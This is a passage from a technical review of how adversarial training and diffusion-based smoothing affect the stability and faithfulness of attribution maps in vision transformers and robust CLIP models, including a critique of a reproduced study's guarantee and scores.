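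Nie and colleagues measured the change in the patch embedding, the linear map that turns pixels into tokens, by splitting its weights into spatial frequencies. FARE's weights respond more strongly than CLIP's to low frequencies, such as gradual changes in brightness, and mostly less strongly to high ones, such as fine texture. The gradient reaches the pixels through these same weights, so if they contain little fine detail, the gradient within each patch cannot contain much either, whatever the later layers do. A gradient map could therefore look smoother after adversarial training because of this first linear step alone. Grad-CAM stops at the tokens, so it does not pass the gradient back through this step.

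The first attention layer changed in a less intuitive way. The class token attends to objects and textures in ordinary CLIP, but to white or featureless regions, often in the background, in FARE. These observations come from pictures, but Nie and colleagues also compared the layer's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP, so after adversarial fine-tuning the layer's output barely depends on the image.

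They explain this by arguing that white areas absorb small perturbations, which gives the model something stable to attend to. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the average similarity is close to 1 even though many random photographs presumably contain no white areas. The output also depends on the value vectors. If these became nearly the same for all patches, the output would be almost constant wherever the model attended. Comparing the attention weights and value vectors separately would show which of them changed.

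The first layer's focus on the background is compatible with the last layer's focus on the object, but it is a problem for methods that combine layers. Rollout would carry the first layer's weights on the background into the final map, even though that layer's output is nearly the same for every image. Gradient weighting could reduce this error if those weights hardly affect the class score.

Nie and colleagues turned their findings into a defence that keeps all of CLIP's weights fixed. It blurs the input slightly and adds the same component to the first block for every image. When they optimised that component on about 2,000 attacked images, the model was more accurate than FARE on both clean and attacked images, averaged over 16 benchmarks. This makes it more likely that the early changes cause the robustness and are not just a side effect. Placing the ordinary later layers behind robust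 early ones and inspecting their attention would show whether the clearer last-layer attention of robust models needs any change in the later layers.

### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied a plain ViT-B/16 in more detail, but they use "adversarial" in a broader sense. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 photographs altered with Gaussian blur or noise, rather than with perturbations chosen to raise its loss. Random noise rarely points in the direction that raises the loss most, so training on it does not constrain the gradient as adversarial training does.

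The strongest blur training raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent. It made little difference to accuracy on noisy or unaltered images, and noise training did not help with blur. Gao and colleagues then applied the final classifier to the class token after every layer. After fine-tuning, the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer on altered images, especially blurred ones. A similar shift after true adversarial training would affect LeGrad, which builds its map from such layer-by-layer scores. But adversarial training could instead make the correct class emerge later, since the robust CLIP models seem to extract basic features later.

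To measure how widely each token spreads its attention, Gao and colleagues used the entropy

$$H=-\sum_jA_{ij}\log A_{ij},$$

which is 0 if token i attends to one token and about 1.39 if it divides its attention equally among four. They compared the entropy for each image with that for its blurred copy, and found the largest difference in the ordinary model. They suggest that fine-tuning helps the model focus on specific patches. This is uncertain, because they first treat a positive difference as more widely spread attention on the altered image and later as the reverse.

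Gao and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, to look for changes in the model's features. For each photograph and its blurred copy, they measured how similar the active features were in the second-to-last layer. The similarities had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning, which they take as a sign that the representations did not change fundamentally. However, two models could use different features and still respond to blur to the same degree. The result also does not conflict with the large changes in CLIP, which came from worst-case attacks and appeared mainly in the first block.

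Other work suggests that adversarial training does change the features. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP and DINO models more closely match human judgments of which images look similar. Some of these models are convolutional. The finding also concerns whole-image features, so it does not show that people would prefer the models' attribution maps.

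### No matched test of transformer formulas

Two arXiv searches found no study that applied Chefer's method, AttnLRP or LibraGrad to both an ordinary transformer and an adversarially trained counterpart. One search was for attribution maps of adversarially trained vision transformers, and the other was for relevance propagation, including AttnLRP, on robust ones. Neither query included Chefer's method or LibraGrad by name, so such a study may exist. The closest result for a standard attribution method was for DenseNet121, a convolutional network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) shows that, after adversarial training, the network's integrated gradients for an ostrich shifted from feather textures to the head, body and legs.

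Santos and colleagues said that extending their work would require attribution designed for transformers, and this condition therefore still appears to be unmet. The existing evidence comes from raw attention, plain gradients and attack losses. It can show that adversarial training changes a transformer, but not how the change would appear in the attribution maps that performed best on ordinary transformers.

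### Verdict on each effect

The example gradients that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues published are some evidence of agreement between robust models. Gradients of robust models with different architectures look like the input image and like one another, while those of ordinary models look like unrelated noise. The correlation with edges does not show how strong this agreement is. Two maps that each had a correlation of 0.56 with the edges, and nothing else in common, would have a correlation of only about 0.31 with each other.

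In the table, "shown" means researchers measured the effect in a transformer, and "suggested" means the support comes from pictures or indirect evidence. There was no separate search for studies of stability or agreement between models, so researchers may have tested effects marked "no test found".

| Effect of adversarial training | Verdict | Evidence in transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients resemble the image | Shown in Swin; suggested in plain vision transformers | Correlation with edges changes from −0.45 to +0.56 in Swin-B; judged by eye in a plain transformer on CIFAR-10 |
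| Sparser maps | No test found | Gradients become much smaller, but sparsity was not compared with ordinary training; last-layer attention looks less sparse |
| Better input-side stability | No test found | The nearly constant output of CLIP's first attention layer is at most a hint |
| Worse output-side stability | No test found | None |
| More agreement between models | Suggested | Example gradients look alike across architectures |
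| More focus on the object | Suggested | Pictures of last-layer attention and patch-attack losses; first-layer attention in CLIP moves to the background |
| Better faithfulness | No test found | None |
| Higher human ratings | No test found | Features match human judgements of similarity better, but nobody rated the maps |

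## Tests of explanation stability in transformers

Adversarial training rewards a model for predicting the right class under attack, but not for computing that prediction in the same way. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each in its own patch, and both patches have a value of 5 in an attention head. The head's output is 5 however it divides its attention between them. If a small change to the image moves the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the class score stays the same, but a raw attention map now highlights the other dog. Weighting the map by gradients doesn't help, because the products also swap, from 4.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 4.5.

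Both maps in this example are correct, since the head switched to the other dog. A map can also move because its formula is unstable, as Grad-CAM++ is when its denominator is close to zero. A stability test measures the movement in both cases but doesn't identify the cause.

### Attacks that move the map

Researchers have deliberately shifted the attribution maps of transformers. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes an attack on three versions of CLIP that use vision transformers as image encoders. In one example, the attack moved the highlighted area from a bench to the wall, but the predicted label was still "bench". Another attack, described in *eXIAA* (2025), changed the maps while the model's confidence in its original prediction changed by less than 5 per cent on average, except at the strongest settings. This attack worked better on transformers than on other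 architectures.

In an older result, the attention map and the prediction change together. According to the thesis *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), a vision transformer's attention largely ignores naturally corrupted patches and the prediction stays correct, but adversarial patches attract the attention and cause a wrong prediction. The change in the map is useful in that case because it shows where the mistake came from.

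### Faithful Vision Transformers

In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2024, first posted in November 2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to stabilize a transformer's attribution maps without adversarial training. They call a transformer faithful if it meets two conditions for every altered image x′ within a distance R of the original x.

The first condition concerns the k patches with the most attention. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of these patches for image x, then

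$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}\ \ge\ \beta .$$

With k = 20 and β = 0.9, at least 18 of the 20 most-attended patches must stay in the set. Their order doesn't matter.

The other condition limits the change in the class probabilities to a Rényi divergence of at most γ. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Hu and colleagues need both conditions because a ranking ignores the size of the scores. The entries of (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2) have the same ranking, but a classifier could respond to the two vectors very differently.

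Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS) leaves the transformer's weights unchanged. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the denoised image to the transformer. It repeats this process many times and averages the results.

The noise makes the original and the altered image hard to tell apart. If they are a Euclidean distance R apart, the Rényi divergence of order α between their noisy versions is at most αR²/(2σ²). Denoising and classification can't increase this divergence, because processing two random inputs in the same way never makes them easier to distinguish. With enough noise, the averaged attention weights must therefore be nearly the same for both images. Hu and colleagues also prove that no other kind of noise could do much better than Gaussian noise.

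### The guarantee and its conditions

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the study and checked its mathematics. They found that one theorem fails in a borderline case and that they could not follow the proof of the main one. They replaced part of it with an earlier result by other researchers. Their printed theorem has its inequality the wrong way round, but the proof gives

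$$\sigma^2 > \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\min(D_{\text{map}},\,D_{\text{class}})} .$$

$D_{\text{map}}$ is the smallest divergence that could push too many patches out of the top k, and $D_{\text{class}}$ is the smallest that could change the predicted class.

The two thresholds can be far apart. Suppose α = 2 and a model gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. $D_{\text{class}}$ is then about 0.33, so noise of 1.8 times R protects the class. For the map, three patches would have to drop out of the top 20 to break the condition. If the patches ranked 18th to 23rd have attention weights of 0.013, 0.012, 0.011, 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008, $D_{\text{map}}$ is only 0.0017, and the noise has to be 24 times R. Many patches have similar weights, so a disturbance too small to change the class can still reorder them.

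The guarantee is also far too weak to cover the attacks in the experiments, so it doesn't explain any gains measured there. Hu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. In the example, this protects the map against changes with a total length of up to 0.33/255, or a third of one step in a single colour value. The attack could change all 150,528 values by up to eight steps each, which gives a length of up to about 3,100/255. Hu and colleagues do note that a limit on each value, rather than on the total length, requires multiplying the noise variance by the number of values.

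The guarantee applies to an average over the noise, which takes many samples to estimate. Hu and colleagues suggest, for example, 100,000 repetitions, which would take almost nine hours per image at the 0.32 seconds they report for denoising one image.

### Gains under attack

Hu and colleagues attacked ViT, DeiT and Swin with ten-step PGD and compared the resulting attribution maps with object outlines. For ViT on ImageNet, smoothing raised the pixel accuracy of Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method from 0.73 to 0.76 and its mIoU from 0.62 to 0.65. This tests the first condition only indirectly, because it measures how well the attacked image's map locates the object, not how much it overlaps with the original image's map.

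They also looked for altered images just outside the radius that their algorithm certifies. They found images that fooled the classifier in 23 per cent of cases at 1.5 times the radius and in 64 per cent at twice the radius. They take this as evidence that the bound is tight. However, the search tried to change the class instead of the map, and Kurek and colleagues could not confirm that the algorithm computes the radius correctly.

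There is reason to be cautious about the published scores. Kurek and colleagues point out that the scores follow a fixed pattern: each attribution method is 0.02 above the one before on every localisation measure, and almost every score is 0.01 higher for DeiT than for ViT and 0.02 higher for Swin. Real measurements are rarely so regular. In the same table, the undefended ViT's classification accuracy varies from 0.78 to 0.82 with the attribution method, although producing an attribution map can't change a prediction. Kurek and colleagues left out the accuracy measure because the original study never defines it.

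### Results of the reproduction

Kurek and colleagues did not have the final code and worked from an outdated demonstration by one of the original researchers. They tested ViT-Base and DeiT-Base on ImageNet only, with two noisy samples per image. Both experimental claims broadly held. Smoothing improved the attacked maps' match with object outlines and the results of removal tests. The scores without smoothing were often lower than in the original study. Grad-CAM's mIoU, for example, was 0.42 instead of 0.58.

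They then combined smoothing with other attribution methods, including Attribution Rollout, a 2022 method that the original study did not use. The table gives the mIoU under attack, without and with smoothing.

| Method | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.37 → 0.36 |
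| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.61 |

Smoothing helped every method on ViT-Base, though it barely improved relevance propagation. On DeiT-Base it helped only three of the six methods and made raw attention clearly worse. Kurek and colleagues suggest that methods without gradients benefit less. The DeiT-Base results fit that explanation, but rollout uses no gradients and gained as much on ViT-Base as the method of Chefer and colleagues.

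The attack may offer a better explanation. PGD is designed to change the predicted class, and a map for the wrong class can highlight the wrong part of the image even if the attribution formula is perfectly stable. Smoothing could improve such a map just by restoring the correct prediction. Computing every map for the same class would separate this effect from a real gain in stability.

Kurek and colleagues also ran the methods without an attack, which shows how much of the lost performance smoothing restores. On ViT-Base, the mIoU of the method of Chefer and colleagues fell from 0.62 to 0.52 under attack and recovered to 0.58 with smoothing. Grad-CAM scored 0.41 without an attack, 0.42 with one and 0.47 with smoothing. The attack didn't lower Grad-CAM's score, so smoothing seems to improve its localisation in general, perhaps because denoising removes fine texture.

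### The energy cost

Running one method over the 4,276 outlined photographs took about an hour without smoothing and ten hours with it, on half of an A100 graphics processor. Smoothing increased energy use by a factor of 5 to 21, depending on the method and model. For raw attention on ViT-Base, it raised estimated emissions from 38 to 617 grams of CO₂.

Hu and colleagues called their method efficient and promising for large-scale use. Kurek and colleagues disagree because it gained only a few percentage points under favourable conditions. Some of the computing time is avoidable, since the code denoised only one image at a time, and they suggest using smaller denoisers and fewer denoising steps. But a guarantee would need far more than the two samples used per image.

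### Training against attacks on the explanation

Another approach is to include the attribution map in adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests this on ResNet20, a small convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 and Grad-CAM. It does not test any transformers.

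Their attacks could change the class and keep the map, change the map and keep the class, or change both. In the simplest version of their training, the loss for an attacked image x̃ with label y is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(\tilde x),\,h_{\theta'}(x)\big) .$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, h is the attribution map, d is the mean squared difference between two maps, and θ′ stands for the original network before adversarial training. The second term penalises the network if its map of the attacked image differs from the original network's map of the clean one.

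Ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't use the explanation map, usually worked at least as well as explanation-aware training. Hahnemann and colleagues tested PGD training and two variants of it, TRADES and MART. Attacks designed to turn the map into a square without changing the predicted class never succeeded against networks trained with any of the three methods. When attacks instead changed the map as much as possible while keeping the class, the average difference between the maps before and after was at most 0.023 for these networks, compared with 0.303 for the explanation-aware version of PGD training and 0.037 for that of TRADES. An epoch of PGD training took 91 seconds, compared with 607 seconds for the explanation-aware version.

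The comparison may be somewhat unfair to explanation-aware training. Hahnemann and colleagues trained networks with the ordinary methods for ten epochs. For each explanation-aware method, they searched for good settings in 30 or 60 trials of three epochs each, then trained the most promising networks for only three more epochs. They say this search often failed for attacks that keep the class. All the defences they tested lowered clean accuracy, by 5 to 22 percentage points.

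The researchers can't explain why ordinary adversarial training protects the Grad-CAM map so well, but they expect the finding to hold for larger networks. One possible reason is that ResNet20 averages its final feature maps, so Grad-CAM divides up the class score. Adversarial training makes that score steadier, which limits how much the map's total can change, at least before Grad-CAM removes negative values. This reason would not apply to a plain vision transformer, where Grad-CAM has no such link to the score.

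### Steady maps that are wrong

Hu et al. and Kurek et al. made attribution maps more stable for transformers without adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to increase stability, and a smoothed ordinary transformer would be a useful control in a study of adversarially trained ones. However, the smoothed map shows how the transformer processes a denoised image, which may differ from how it processes the original.

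Stability is also easy to achieve with a useless map. A method that marked the same patches in every photograph would meet the first condition of Hu and colleagues at every distance R. A model with robust predictions would then count as faithful under their definition, even though the map would contain no information about its decisions. Kurek and colleagues therefore prefer to call such a model robust rather than faithful. Attention rollout comes close to this case. Its maps for ViT-B/16 were the most stable in the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, but they were nearly flat.

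Hahnemann and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier training methods that only compare a network's maps with each other, since a network could satisfy them by producing one constant map. They also compare its clean maps with those of the original network. This rules out a constant map but assumes that the original maps are correct. If the original network relied on the background and adversarial training made it rely on the object instead, an accurate map would have to change, and this comparison would count the change as an error.
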